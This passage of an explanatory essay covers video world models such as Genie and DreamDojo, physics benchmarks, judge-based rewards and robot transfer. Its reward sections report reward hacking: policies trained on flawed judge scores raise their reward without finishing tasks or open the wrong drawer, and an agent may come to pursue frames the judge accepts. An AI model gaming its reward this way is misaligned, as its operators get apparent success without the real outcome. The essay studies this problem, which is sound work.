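Some of the reported durations measure different things. The Indian Express reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. But Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that Genie 3's worlds already stayed largely consistent for several minutes, so the doubling probably refers to Genie 3's one-minute visual memory. Users may also get shorter sessions than the model can sustain. Public Genie 3 sessions stopped after 60 seconds in February 2026, according to Starling Lab (2026).

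A few minutes may be enough for an agent to practise closing a drawer, but it is very little time to raise one. The agent could not meet the same person the next day, or see in the evening the results of what it did that morning. Developers could start a new scene from the same picture and describe the earlier events in text, but the shared past would then have to come from the text.

### What real footage leaves out

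Even if a developer used only genuine recordings and disclosed every source, much of the world would be missing from them.

People don't film everything. Dong and colleagues used video from 14,019 people in 116 kinds of places, including homes, bakeries and repair shops, which is unusually broad. But every one of the 1.15 million clips shows someone handling something, so a model could learn little from them about lying awake or waiting for bad news. The contributors also wore the cameras on their heads and presumably knew when they were recording, and few people would steal from the till or shout at a child while recording. A model trained on this footage would therefore have few examples of what people avoid doing on camera, just as the dashcam recordings contained few crashes.

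Developers then make their own selection. Bruce and colleagues searched for keywords related to platform games, then discarded most of the clips. Gao and colleagues cropped each frame to its centre. For their test, Dong and colleagues picked 150 clips in which the handled objects were large enough for software to outline accurately, which would tend to exclude pills and needles. These choices are sensible for training or testing a model, but each changes which parts of life the model learns or which mistakes its developers notice.

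An imbalance in the footage can also affect what a generated character does. Parker-Holder and colleagues' outtakes from Genie 2 include a character that does parkour instead of snowboarding. This may be because characters in the training videos ran and jumped much more often than they snowboarded.

Slow consequences are missing for another reason, which is that the training clips are too short to show them. The clips that Dong and colleagues used last 94 seconds on average. Gao and colleagues trained DreamDojo on sequences of only 13 frames, which last little more than a second at the rate they used for robot recordings. A model trained this way can learn what fresh and rotten eggplants look like, but no training sequence shows one turning into the other. Similarly, someone who has fallen in the street may get up, thank the person who helped, and develop a headache six hours later. If a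 camera ever recorded the headache, it would be in a different clip, with nothing to connect it to the fall. A language model such as Gemini could add the headache to the plot of a generated world, but its knowledge that a fall can cause a later headache need not have come from the footage.

Dong and colleagues point out that an object's response to touch depends on its mass, friction and stiffness, which a single frame doesn't fully reveal. The hand also covers the point of contact, and forces are never visible. They suggest that this partly explains a limit they found when they increased the training video from 300 to 30,000 hours. They compared the outlines of hands and objects in the generated video with those in the recording, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They estimate that unlimited footage of this kind would raise the score to about 0.80 for hands but only 0.57 for objects,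 while measurement errors would limit even a perfect video to about 0.9. Hands have an advantage because the model receives their movements as input but has to predict how the object responds. The estimate assumes that the trend continues beyond 30,000 hours, but it suggests that more footage alone will not supply the physical information missing from the video.

Other sensors can record some of what video misses. Waymo's model generates lidar data, Genie 4 generates sound, and the people in Gao and colleagues' laboratory wore gloves that tracked their hands. But none of these sensors records smell, how heavy a pan feels, or whether a burn hurts.

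Footage shows pain only through faces, posture and voices, which can mislead. An actor can fall and groan convincingly without being hurt, and someone with a broken wrist may smile and say it's nothing. If Genie's undisclosed training videos include films and games, a generated pedestrian's wince may be learned as much from actors and animators as from injured people. Training to predict the next frame doesn't teach the network to separate acted pain from real pain unless the difference is visible or audible.

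Footage also contains things that were never in the scene, such as film grain, which a person standing there would not see. The sample prompts that Google DeepMind published for Genie 4 include requests for film grain, camera shake, lens flares and motion blur.

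## Do video world models learn how things work or how footage looks?

Training penalises a video world model's errors on film grain and on falling cups by the same formula. Both are patterns in the recordings, and so are laws of motion. If every dropped cup in the footage speeds up at the same rate, that rate is one of the footage's statistics. The objection that a model learns only the statistics of recordings therefore doesn't settle whether it has learned how things work. That depends on which regularities it has learned and whether its predictions stay correct in situations the footage doesn't cover.

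Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, give a precise account of what a model would ideally learn. A scene has a physical state z, such as the positions and speeds of the objects in it. A rule F determines how the state changes, and a function R turns the state into a picture:

z_{t+1} ≈ z_t + δ F(z_t)

I_t = R(z_t)

Here δ is the time between frames and I_t is frame t. A model has learned how things work to the extent that part of it functions as z and F. But a network could also predict frames without them, by matching the current frames to similar training clips and continuing the same way. Where footage is plentiful, both methods give much the same predictions, so we can't tell from the loss which one the network uses.

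An impressive clip can't show whether a model has learned how things work or only how footage looks. Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 can make a basketball bounce downstairs with believable gravity and deformation, according to *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), but it could have learned this by imitating the many videos of bouncing balls. The two ways of learning lead to different predictions in scenes unlike any in the footage, and when someone changes one thing, such as the friction of a table, and leaves everything else alone. An agent's new actions are changes of this sort. A model can fit its footage perfectly and still be wrong about them, because of the hidden reasons behind the recorded actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore doesn't count a model that generates plausible video as a world model unless it predicts how the future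 changes with the robot's actions. Researchers can also look inside the network for something that corresponds to z, alter it, and check whether the picture changes to match.

### Balls outside the training range

Kang and colleagues tested video models in a two-dimensional world whose state and rules they knew exactly. A physics program produced clips of a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball moving sideways as it fell. They trained the models from scratch on up to 3 million clips. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. Software then measured how fast the balls moved in the generated frames.

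For speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest model's average speed error on the rolling ball was 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring software produced on the true clips. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 after 30,000 clips, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

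Kang and colleagues concluded from the models' mistakes that they were imitating the closest training example. After training on fast balls only, the models tended to speed up a slow ball. When the training also included mirror images of the clips, a slow ball rolling right would sometimes reverse direction. In another test, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then tested it on blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 test cases, it turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls. Across such tests, the models matched examples by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape. In a generated kitchen, a model that does this might turn an object into a different one of the same colour.

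The models' rule was still reasonable given their training clips. If every ball in the clips is fast, they fit "balls in this world are fast" as well as they fit the law of inertia. A person prefers inertia partly because they have spent a lifetime watching other objects move, and these models had no such experience. The experiment therefore shows that training on prediction doesn't guarantee that a model learns the right law, but it doesn't show what a much larger model will learn from millions of varied videos.

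Kang and colleagues' results suggest that variety in the training data matters. In a second simulated world, where objects fell and hit each other, each scene combined four of eight kinds of object. The researchers tested the largest model on ten combinations it had never seen. Human raters judged 67% of its videos physically wrong when it had trained on six other combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training clips also grew tenfold, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

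### Real experiments

Synthetic balls may be an unfair test for a model trained on real video. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) therefore filmed 66 real experiments for Physics-IQ, the benchmark in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. In another, a kettlebell or a sheet of paper drops onto a pillow. The model receives three seconds of video or a single frame, usually with a description, and generates the next five seconds. The score combines where, when and how much movement occurs with a pixel-by-pixel comparison. A score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the recording as a second take of the same experiment.

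In January 2025 the best model scored 29.5, and the models that made the most realistic-looking videos were no better at physics. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* that scores have risen a good deal since then.

| Model | Starting point | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | One frame | 10.0 |
| Sora 2 | One frame | 42.3 |
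| Sora 2, best of 16 attempts | One frame | 46.4 |
| VideoPoet, the best model in January 2025 | Several frames | 29.5 |
| MAGI-1 | Several frames | 55.2 |
| MAGI-1, guided and best of 16 attempts | Several frames | 62.0 |

Yuan and colleagues kept the attempt that came closest to the predictions of V-JEPA 2, a network that learned from video by predicting hidden parts of it in compressed form. In the guided version, they also used those predictions to steer each attempt while MAGI-1 was generating it. The gains suggest that these generators can produce video with more realistic physics than they usually do, and that a network can learn something about physics just by predicting video, though Yuan and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 did poorly on weight and friction.

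The improvement was less striking to human viewers. When people compared the physics of MAGI-1's ordinary and improved videos, they chose the improved one in 54.9% of the cases where they had a preference. Using a vision-language model, the usual kind of judge, to select videos worked worse. Selecting with Qwen2.5-VL lowered MAGI-1's single-frame score from 29.8 to 25.0, while the newer Qwen3-VL raised it only to 30.2.

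A gap of a few points between two models' scores means little. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and found unclear prompts for 69 of its 198 test videos. In 59 videos, movement unrelated to the experiment affected the score. Correcting these problems moved Wan 2.2 from first to third among six models. Under the original scoring, Rädsch and colleagues ranked Wan 2.2 first and Sora 2 last, but Yuan and colleagues scored Sora 2 four points higher than Wan 2.2. The rise from 10 to 42 between Sora and Sora 2 is much harder to attribute to such problems.

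### Changing one thing at a time

A model can do well on Physics-IQ by knowing how dominoes usually fall. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated motion changes correctly when gravity, friction or initial speed changes. It used a physics simulator to create everyday scenes, such as one where a book slides into a can and tips it onto a shelf only if the book is fast enough. Ten video models received the first frame and a prompt with the physical values.

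Li and colleagues estimated the gravity in each generated video by replaying the scene in the simulator at many strengths of gravity and finding the closest match. This method was off by 3.6% on correct videos. The gravity in videos from the best model, MiniMax-H3, was off by 73.5%. Within a scene, the gravity in the prompt had almost no relation to the gravity in the video, with correlations from −0.13 to +0.16, compared with +0.77 for correct videos. When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, MiniMax-H3 moved objects as if gravity were 11.8 m/s², a little stronger than on Earth.

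The models may still have learned something about gravity. Almost all footage comes from Earth, and none of it has a caption giving the local gravity in metres per second squared. A model could represent falling quite well and still fail to connect the number 1.62 with slow falling. Further training partly supports this explanation. Li and colleagues trained one of the models on simulated videos labelled with their physical values, then tested it on four kinds of interaction left out of that training. Its speed error fell from 93% to 13–16%, and its gravity error from 140% to 40–69%. However, the objects and the ranges of values were familiar, so this test is more like Kang and colleagues' test of new combinations than their test of balls with values outside the training range.

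Li and colleagues also paired scenes in which a change of conditions reverses the outcome, like the slow and fast books. A model had to get both outcomes right. The best model did so in 42.1% of the cases that software could judge, but its prompts described what should happen. When the prompts left out the outcomes in question, no model got above 12%. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that a generated apple may fall either because the model has learned how apples move or because the prompt mentions falling. In these scenes, a good part of the success seems to have come from the prompt.

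None of the ten models lets an agent act in it frame by frame. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) describes a model that does, trained and tested in eight simulated environments. The model predicted the effects of actions well in familiar conditions and less well in unfamiliar ones. The decline was greatest for materials that deform on contact, particles, and bodies with many joints to control.

Large generators produce so many unusable videos that it is hard to test whether they copy the nearest case, as Kang and colleagues' small models did. For *PhysWeep* (2026), the open model LTX-Video generated 130 clips of a swinging pendulum, and only one passed the checks for inclusion in the analysis.

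### What researchers find inside

Evidence from inside the networks gives more support to the idea that they learn structure. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on flat pictures without depth measurements. They used probes, which are small, simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered how far away the parts of a scene were, and did so early in generation, when a person would still see mostly noise.

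A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it. Chen and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the internal activity that encoded the scene's layout, and the generated picture changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the network builds something like part of z when it generates a picture.

Video generators seem to learn geometry too. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, trained small networks to predict three-dimensional properties from the internal features of video models. The best video generators did very well, sometimes better than models built specifically for three-dimensional tasks.

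There is some evidence that video models learn physical properties, but it is weaker. In *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the features of a video generator to estimate how bouncy an object was, how thick a liquid was and how much friction a surface had. The estimates were useful but less accurate than those from visual cues chosen by hand. It is easier to recognise bounciness in a video that shows the bounce than to generate the right bounce beforehand, which may be why these results look better than Li and colleagues'.

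*PhyCo* (2026) trained a video-generating model to control bounciness using only simulations of bouncing balls, then applied the control to a person jumping on a trampoline. At a low setting, the person landed and did not rebound. A model that had only memorised how bouncing balls look would have had little basis for producing this result with a person. However, this is one example the researchers chose to show, so it doesn't establish how often the control works.

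The broadest claims are about Veo 3. In *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave it pictures and instructions for tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. It could often outline objects, simulate the use of tools and complete symmetrical patterns. On small mazes, it drew a correct path in at least one of ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Mazes are a fair test of more than appearance, since a path through a wall can look as good as a path around it. But a language model rewrites prompts before they reach Veo 3, so some of the reasoning might happen in that model. Wiedemer and colleagues found that a Gemini language model could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

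### When good behaviour requires a causal model

Probes and benchmarks each test only a few cases. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, also at Google DeepMind, proved a more general result in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). An agent that makes nearly the best decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model represents which variables affect which, and with what probabilities.

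A simplified example with invented numbers shows the idea. An agent bets on whether a cup will slide off a tray, and earns a point if it is right. The cup never slides off a level tray, but slides off a tilted one with probability p. An experimenter tilts the tray with probability q and tells the agent q. Betting that the cup will slide earns q × p on average, and betting that it will stay earns 1 − q × p. The best agent therefore changes its bet when

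q × p = 1/2

An observer who sees the agent switch at q = 0.625 can infer that p is 0.8. The agent never stated this probability, but it could not have switched at the right point without somehow taking it into account. Richens and Everitt use switching points like this to recover the probabilities and causal links among all the variables that affect the agent's score. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong.

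The proof depends on strong assumptions. The changes must include interventions on every variable that matters to the score, and random mixtures of those interventions. The agent must know which change has occurred. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise an agent could always do the same thing and learn nothing. The decision, like a bet on the cup, must not alter the variables that determine the score.

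Current video models don't meet the theorem's main condition. If we treat each predicted frame as a decision scored by its accuracy, the condition requires predictions to stay nearly as good as possible under every relevant change. But models failed badly after a single change in Kang and colleagues' tests with balls and Li and colleagues' gravity tests. So the theorem gives no reason to think these models have a full causal model. It doesn't show that they lack causal structure either, because a model can be right about some parts of a scene and wrong about others.

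The last assumption also excludes an agent that pushes cups instead of betting on them. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that change their environment. It shows that reliable success at long enough sequences of goals requires an accurate predictive model. But it assumes that the agent can observe the full state of the environment, which a camera in a kitchen doesn't show.

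Even an agent that satisfied every assumption inside a generated world would learn the causal structure of *that* world. In the driving example above, an agent that coped perfectly with every change to the generated street would have learned that braking causes children to enter the road.

### How much structure, and in which domains

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models on very slow and very fast balls, then showed them balls of medium speed. The models tended to make these balls slower or faster, but as the researchers narrowed the gap between the training speeds, the models kept most of the medium balls at the right speed. The same kind of network thus appears to copy cases when examples are sparse and to follow a law when they are dense. In this sense, the difference between "structure" and "statistics" is a matter of degree that depends on how well the footage covers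 the scene in question.

The evidence that video models learn structure is strong for the layout of visible scenes. Footage from a moving camera provides evidence about depth, and researchers can find representations of depth inside the networks. The evidence is next strongest for common movements of solid objects, where the models can often handle new combinations of familiar things. Even so, *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists objects that appear, vanish or deform impossibly among the persistent failures of video models. As *World Models* (2026) explains, the models generally capture regularities that usually agree with physics, but nothing forces them to obey it.

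The evidence is weakest where the outcome depends on exact forces, friction or how a material deforms. Even when the point of contact is visible, the image may be too coarse to determine the outcome. Kang and colleagues found that their models could not reliably predict whether a ball would fit through a gap when the two differed in size by about a pixel.

An eggplant going into a sink is therefore a fairly favourable case, because the eggplant is solid, visible and moves in a familiar way, although the moment when the gripper touches it is harder to predict. For the person who has fallen in the street, a model may get the pavement and the fall right, but none of these benchmarks or probes tests whether it represents the person's injuries or wishes.

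## Where do an agent's goals come from inside a generated world?

Even a perfectly accurate video world model would give an agent nothing to aim for without a reward. Whatever assigns the reward will help shape what the agent comes to pursue.

### Three sources of reward

One source of an agent's goals is a reward predictor, a network that learns from labelled examples. Dreamer 4's reward output learned from Minecraft's log. Hafner and colleagues also trained an output that estimates future reward, so the agent can work towards a reward beyond the end of a short rollout. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), one model predicts both the next frames and whether the robot has succeeded.

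A reward predictor depends on its labels. In Minecraft, these can come from the game's log of events. Video of a real kitchen has no such log, so someone has to watch it and mark the successes. The predictor then learns what success looked like to that person.

A judge model doesn't need labels for each task, because it has already learned from images and text what an eggplant in a sink looks like. *World-Gymnast* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The model receives every third frame of a rollout along with the instruction, writes two or three sentences of reasoning and gives a score of 0 or 1. The prompt warns that the video comes from a prediction model and may contain artifacts. The warning is sensible, but it makes some rollouts harder to score. If the eggplant vanishes from the gripper and reappears in the sink, the judge could treat that as a glitch in a successful attempt or as a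 failure.

Judge models also make mistakes on video of real robots. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics. The model gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it, and only two out of five to an attempt in which the robot had opened the drawer. *VLAW* (2026) found that its judge was too optimistic when asked for a plain yes or no. It therefore counted a success only when the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the false successes among 40 hand-labelled rollouts.

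The third source is the reward circuits that programmers would build into a brain-like AGI. Nobody has built such an agent, so there are no experiments. In a generated world, its circuits could respond only to the sights and, in Genie 4, sounds that the model generates. A circuit that rewards food in the mouth would have nothing to respond to, but one that reacts to a smile or a cry would work. Such circuits could give reward at any moment, without an instruction or a finished task. They would also stay with the agent when it left the generated world, unlike GPT-4o, which is only part of the training software. But a circuit simple enough to write by hand might also respond to a smile on a poster.

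### SIMA 2 practises in Genie 3

Google DeepMind has used a judge model to train an agent in photorealistic generated streets. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the agent, which is built from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller general models. The agent receives video frames and an instruction and responds with key presses and mouse movements. It learned to act mainly from recordings of people playing video games, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. All of this earlier training took place in games and research simulators.

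The team then added two more Gemini models so that the agent could improve without further demonstrations. One sets tasks that the agent can probably achieve from where it is, and can steer it towards skills that need work. The other, the judge, scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team adjusted the judge's prompt until the scores matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. The agent trains on its own scored attempts, and later generations can learn from them too, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025).

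The team first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. Gemini, the judge, scored the agent on a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries. The agent began with passing scores on fewer than a quarter of them and ended with passing scores on all of them and a higher average than experienced human players. ASKA also allows a check independent of Gemini's scores, because the game's own program determines whether the agent has built a shelter. When people gave the agent instructions for progressing through the game, the version trained on tasks from the task setter got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

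With Genie 3, the team trained the agent in urban scenes and tested it in natural ones. In most tasks, the agent had to find its way to something, such as a lollipop in a candy store or, in the test scenes, a red mushroom. The team does not say whether people or Gemini wrote these tasks. After practice, the agent's scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and it did better than the original agent on most of the natural ones.

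The agent had not practised in the natural scenes, so it must have learned something more general than the layout of particular streets. But Genie 3 generated both kinds of scene, and the gains appear to be measured by the Gemini judge's scores. If the judge is lenient about distance, an agent that learned to stop short of the lollipop would also score well with the mushroom. The agent and the judge are both Gemini models, so they may make some of the same mistakes about what they see. There was no game program to check whether the agent had succeeded, and the team did not test it in the physical world. The team calls the experiment a preliminary example and presents robotics as a future application.

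### One mistake among eight rollouts

The SIMA Team does not give the formula that turns scores into changes in the agent. *World-Gymnast* does, and it shows what happens when a judge makes a mistake. The policy attempts the same task K times from the same opening frame, and the judge gives each rollout k a reward r_k. The program then computes an advantage A_k, which expresses how much better or worse that rollout did than the rest of its group:

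μ = (1/K) Σ_k r_k

σ = √[ (1/(K − 1)) Σ_k (r_k − μ)² ]

A_k = (r_k − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Every action in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

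*World-Gymnast* uses groups of eight. Suppose that the judge gives three of the eight eggplant rollouts a 1 and the other five a 0. In two of the three, the generated eggplant is in the sink. In the third, it is on the counter behind the tap, and from the camera's angle it looks as if it is in the sink. The average is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.52. Each rollout with a 1 therefore gets an advantage of

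(1 − 0.375) / 0.52 ≈ +1.21

and each rollout with a 0 gets about −0.72. Training reinforces the movements that left the eggplant behind the tap exactly as strongly as the movements that put it in the sink.

A correct judge would have given only two rollouts a 1. The advantages would then have been about +1.62 for each success and −0.54 for every other rollout, including the one with the eggplant behind the tap. So the mistake rewards a failure and reinforces the real successes about a quarter less.

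If all eight rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero, and *World-Gymnast* drops the group from training. This saves computing time when a task is too easy or too hard. But once the judge wrongly scores every rollout of a task as a success, training on that task no longer corrects the policy.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

One mistake by the judge in one group does little harm. If its mistakes were random, they would favour no particular behaviour, and over thousands of rollouts the movements that work would still earn more reward on average. A mistake is dangerous when the judge makes it whenever the policy behaves in a certain way, because training then makes that behaviour more common.

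In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a hand-built simulator, where they could compare the judge's scores with the true state. A robot arm had to fit a nut in place, and the judge often reported success before the arm had finished. When they trained a policy on these scores alone, its reward rose, but it never completed the task. They reduced the problem by having a second model rewrite the judge's instruction, using a few correctly labelled demonstrations. The procedure weighted avoiding false successes 100 times as heavily as recognising true ones. Too much weight on avoiding false successes can produce a judge that never reports success, so they ran the procedure several times and kept the best instruction.

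A developer who checked that robot's success rate would at least notice that something was wrong. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a problem that such a check can miss. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a reward model that watches video. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the upper drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points for both Robometer and a second reward model, RoboReward-8B.

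| Source of reward | Middle drawer opened | Failed by opening the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of the drawers | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With either reward model, the robot became better at the task but also more likely to open the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical robot without further training. It opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after Robometer training, compared with 8.3% before that training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

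Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained robot, Robometer scores the success higher about 85% of the time, which is accurate by the usual measure. Most of these failures are attempts that get nowhere, which are easy to recognise. When the failure is an opened upper drawer, Robometer scores the success higher only about 54% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

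Luo and colleagues explain the result with a known formula for training with a penalty on departing from the initial policy. If p_0(τ) is the initial probability of rollout τ and r(τ) is its reward, the best policy under the penalty produces that rollout with a probability p(τ) proportional to

p_0(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 17 rollouts in 100 open the middle drawer and score 0.80, 14 open the upper drawer and score 0.75, and 69 get nowhere and score 0.20. (The scores are invented.) With β = 0.5, the formula gives 34% middle drawer, 25% upper drawer and 41% nowhere. The right drawer scores higher than the wrong one, but both become more common because both score far above the attempts that get nowhere.

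On a second task, stacking cubes, Luo and colleagues used this reasoning before training to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack with the wrong cube. Stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

Their remedy was to have the simulator redraw each attempt with every object the instruction did not name back in its original place, and to score those frames instead. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, and training with Robometer raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. A video world model has no list of object positions to reset, so developers would have to find another way to remove the upper drawer's movement from the frames.

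### Three goals, one score

The robot that opened the wrong drawer had learned something closer to "open a drawer" than "open the middle drawer", because its reward model barely distinguished the two during training. The eggplant case is similarly ambiguous because the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is about real eggplants, generated eggplants or frames that the judge accepts, as long as those goals call for the same behavior.

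Nothing in the generated kitchen can fulfil the goal about real eggplants. An agent with that goal earns reward only if it believes the frames show a real kitchen and acts on that belief. If it realized the kitchen was generated, it might see no point in moving the eggplant. The table therefore assumes that the agent has not realized this.

| What happens in the rollout | Agent that wants a real eggplant in a real sink | Agent that wants the generated eggplant in the sink | Agent that wants frames the judge accepts | Reward |
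|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eggplant is in the sink and the judge accepts it | Satisfied, but mistaken about where it is | Satisfied | Satisfied | 1 |
| The eggplant is behind the tap and the judge accepts it | Not satisfied, if it notices | Not satisfied, if it notices | Satisfied | 1 |
| The eggplant is in the sink and the judge rejects it | Satisfied, but mistaken about where it is | Satisfied | Not satisfied | 0 |

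When the judge is wrong, the reward fits only the goal of producing frames the judge accepts. A better judge therefore removes a source of pressure towards that goal, but even a perfect judge would not push the agent towards a goal about real eggplants.

What an agent learns depends on the concepts it already has as well as on reward. SIMA 2 started with Gemini's knowledge of language, so it had some concept of a mushroom before it searched for one in Genie 3. Training may more easily attach a goal to an existing concept than build a new concept for "frames that score above 50". If so, the goal refers to whatever the existing concept refers to. This is probably the best reason to expect something better than a goal about pictures, but the SIMA 2 experiment didn't test it. The agent followed instructions, and its scores don't show whether it valued reaching mushrooms as an end in itself.

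### What a generated pedestrian can teach

The same three goals are possible in the pedestrian case, but it is much less clear what it means for a generated person to be well.

The judge can conclude that a generated eggplant is in the sink when it is behind the tap, and a view from another angle can reveal the mistake. A generated pedestrian, however, may have no hidden pain for the judge to miss. If she smiles and walks away, her smile isn't hiding an aching wrist. If the model later generates her wincing at the corner, it is making a new prediction, not revealing a pain she already had. A goal about the pedestrian is therefore very hard to tell apart from a goal about the frames.

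Developers could give a character in the generated world hidden facts. For example, a language model could keep a note that her wrist is broken and answer the agent's questions accordingly, and the reward could depend on whether the agent gets her to a doctor. The agent would then have a reason to ask what is wrong. This would be better than a judge that scores the agent by whether she smiles. SIMA 2's rubric, by contrast, takes off points for unnecessary actions, and a judge might count a second question as one. But the note is still only text, so the agent doesn't relieve anyone's pain by responding to it correctly.

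Even so, a generated street can teach an agent a lot. Footage of real accidents shows people cradling an injured arm, bystanders crouching down to talk, and paramedics asking questions before they lift anyone. An agent could learn to do these things. If the model sometimes generates a person who smiles and then faints, the agent could also learn not to leave as soon as someone smiles.

When a real person's pain eases, the relief often causes a smile, which is why the smile is worth noticing. In the generated street, the network produces the smile from patterns in its footage, so the agent's reward follows changes in how people look even though no one ever feels better. Built-in reward circuits would have the same problem, since a circuit that responds when a distressed face relaxes would also respond to a generated face.

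All this assumes that generated people feel nothing. If a future model simulated people in enough detail for them to suffer, the agent would have someone to help, and the developers would have a strong reason not to make that person fall ten thousand times.

### Stories and pretend play

One reply is that children also learn kindness through make-believe. A four-year-old bandages her teddy bear and cries over an orphan in a film, and we don't expect her to grow up caring only about toys and fictional characters. If make-believe can help a child learn to care about real people, perhaps a generated world can do the same for an agent.

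The example shows that practising on something without feelings need not fix a person's concern on that thing. But the child also has experience from outside the game. She has grazed her own knees, so she knows what a bandage is for. She also lives with people who get hurt. If she bites her brother, he cries because it hurts, and he may stay away from her all afternoon even if their parents make him smile and say he's fine. She usually knows that the game is pretend, and when she feeds the bear imaginary soup, she doesn't expect it to swallow. An agent raised entirely in generated streets would have no injuries of its own and no real people to compare with the generated ones, and it might not know that anything was pretend.

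Stories can also describe feelings that a face hides. A narrator can explain that a girl smiled because she didn't want to worry her mother, while a video of the same scene may show only the smile. An agent built on a language model, such as SIMA 2, has learned from a great deal of human writing, so it may enter the generated street already knowing that people in pain sometimes smile. But this knowledge doesn't ensure that the agent cares about their pain, and a judge that scores the final frames would still reward the smile.

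An agent raised only in a generated world is more like a child who has never met another person or felt pain, and who gets a sweet whenever a face on a screen turns cheerful. It would be rash to expect her to grow up caring about people. Ordinary children hear stories while also living with a family, so their example supports using generated worlds alongside contact with real people, but not in place of it.

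## Do skills learned in generated worlds work on real objects and roads?

Robots that practise in generated worlds can get better at handling real objects, and some published trials report large improvements. But the trials are small and cover short tasks, such as closing a drawer or packing a backpack. Every system tested also learned from recordings of real robots or real driving, so the trials test what generated practice adds to real experience.

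### A drawer, a sink and a basket

*World-Gymnast* (February 2026) offers the most direct comparison. The researchers tried three ways to improve one robot policy: practice in a generated world, practice in a hand-built simulator and further imitation. They then ran every version on real robot arms.

The starting policy is OpenVLA-OFT, a network with about seven billion adjustable weights that receives a camera image and an instruction and outputs arm movements. It had learned to imitate expert demonstrations from BridgeData V2, a public collection of recordings made with the WidowX robot arm. The generated world comes from WorldGym, a video world model less than a tenth the size of OpenVLA-OFT. WorldGym learned from a broad pool of robot recordings and keeps the last 20 frames as context.

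Each rollout starts from a still image and an instruction. The policy acts for up to 40 steps, GPT-4o decides whether it succeeded, and the program compares eight attempts at a time. The 17 practice tasks include putting an eggplant into a pot, lifting a battery and stacking one cup on another. None of the four tasks in the real test is among them. Practice takes one to two days on four graphics processors.

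The researchers ran the real test on AutoEval, a public facility where a robot arm attempts a task and a second policy then resets the scene. AutoEval gives a policy ten attempts at each task. The researchers repeated this five times to estimate the standard error, shown after the ± sign in the table.

| Task on the real robot | Imitation only | More imitation, including generated successes | Practice in the SIMPLER simulator | Practice in the generated world |
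|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10% | 30 ± 10% | 34 ± 7% | 58 ± 4% |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6% | 60 ± 8% | 74 ± 5% | 62 ± 6% |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4 ± 4% | 10 ± 3% | 32 ± 10% | 72 ± 10% |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8 ± 4% | 17 ± 17% | 40 ± 10% | 78 ± 2% |

After practice in a generated world, the policy's success rate at getting the eggplant into the sink rose from 4% to 72%. The researchers describe this as an 18-fold improvement, but 4% of 50 attempts is only two successes. One more success before practice would have made the improvement 12-fold, and one fewer would have made it 36-fold. The gain of 68 percentage points is a steadier measure, since either change would have moved it by only two points.

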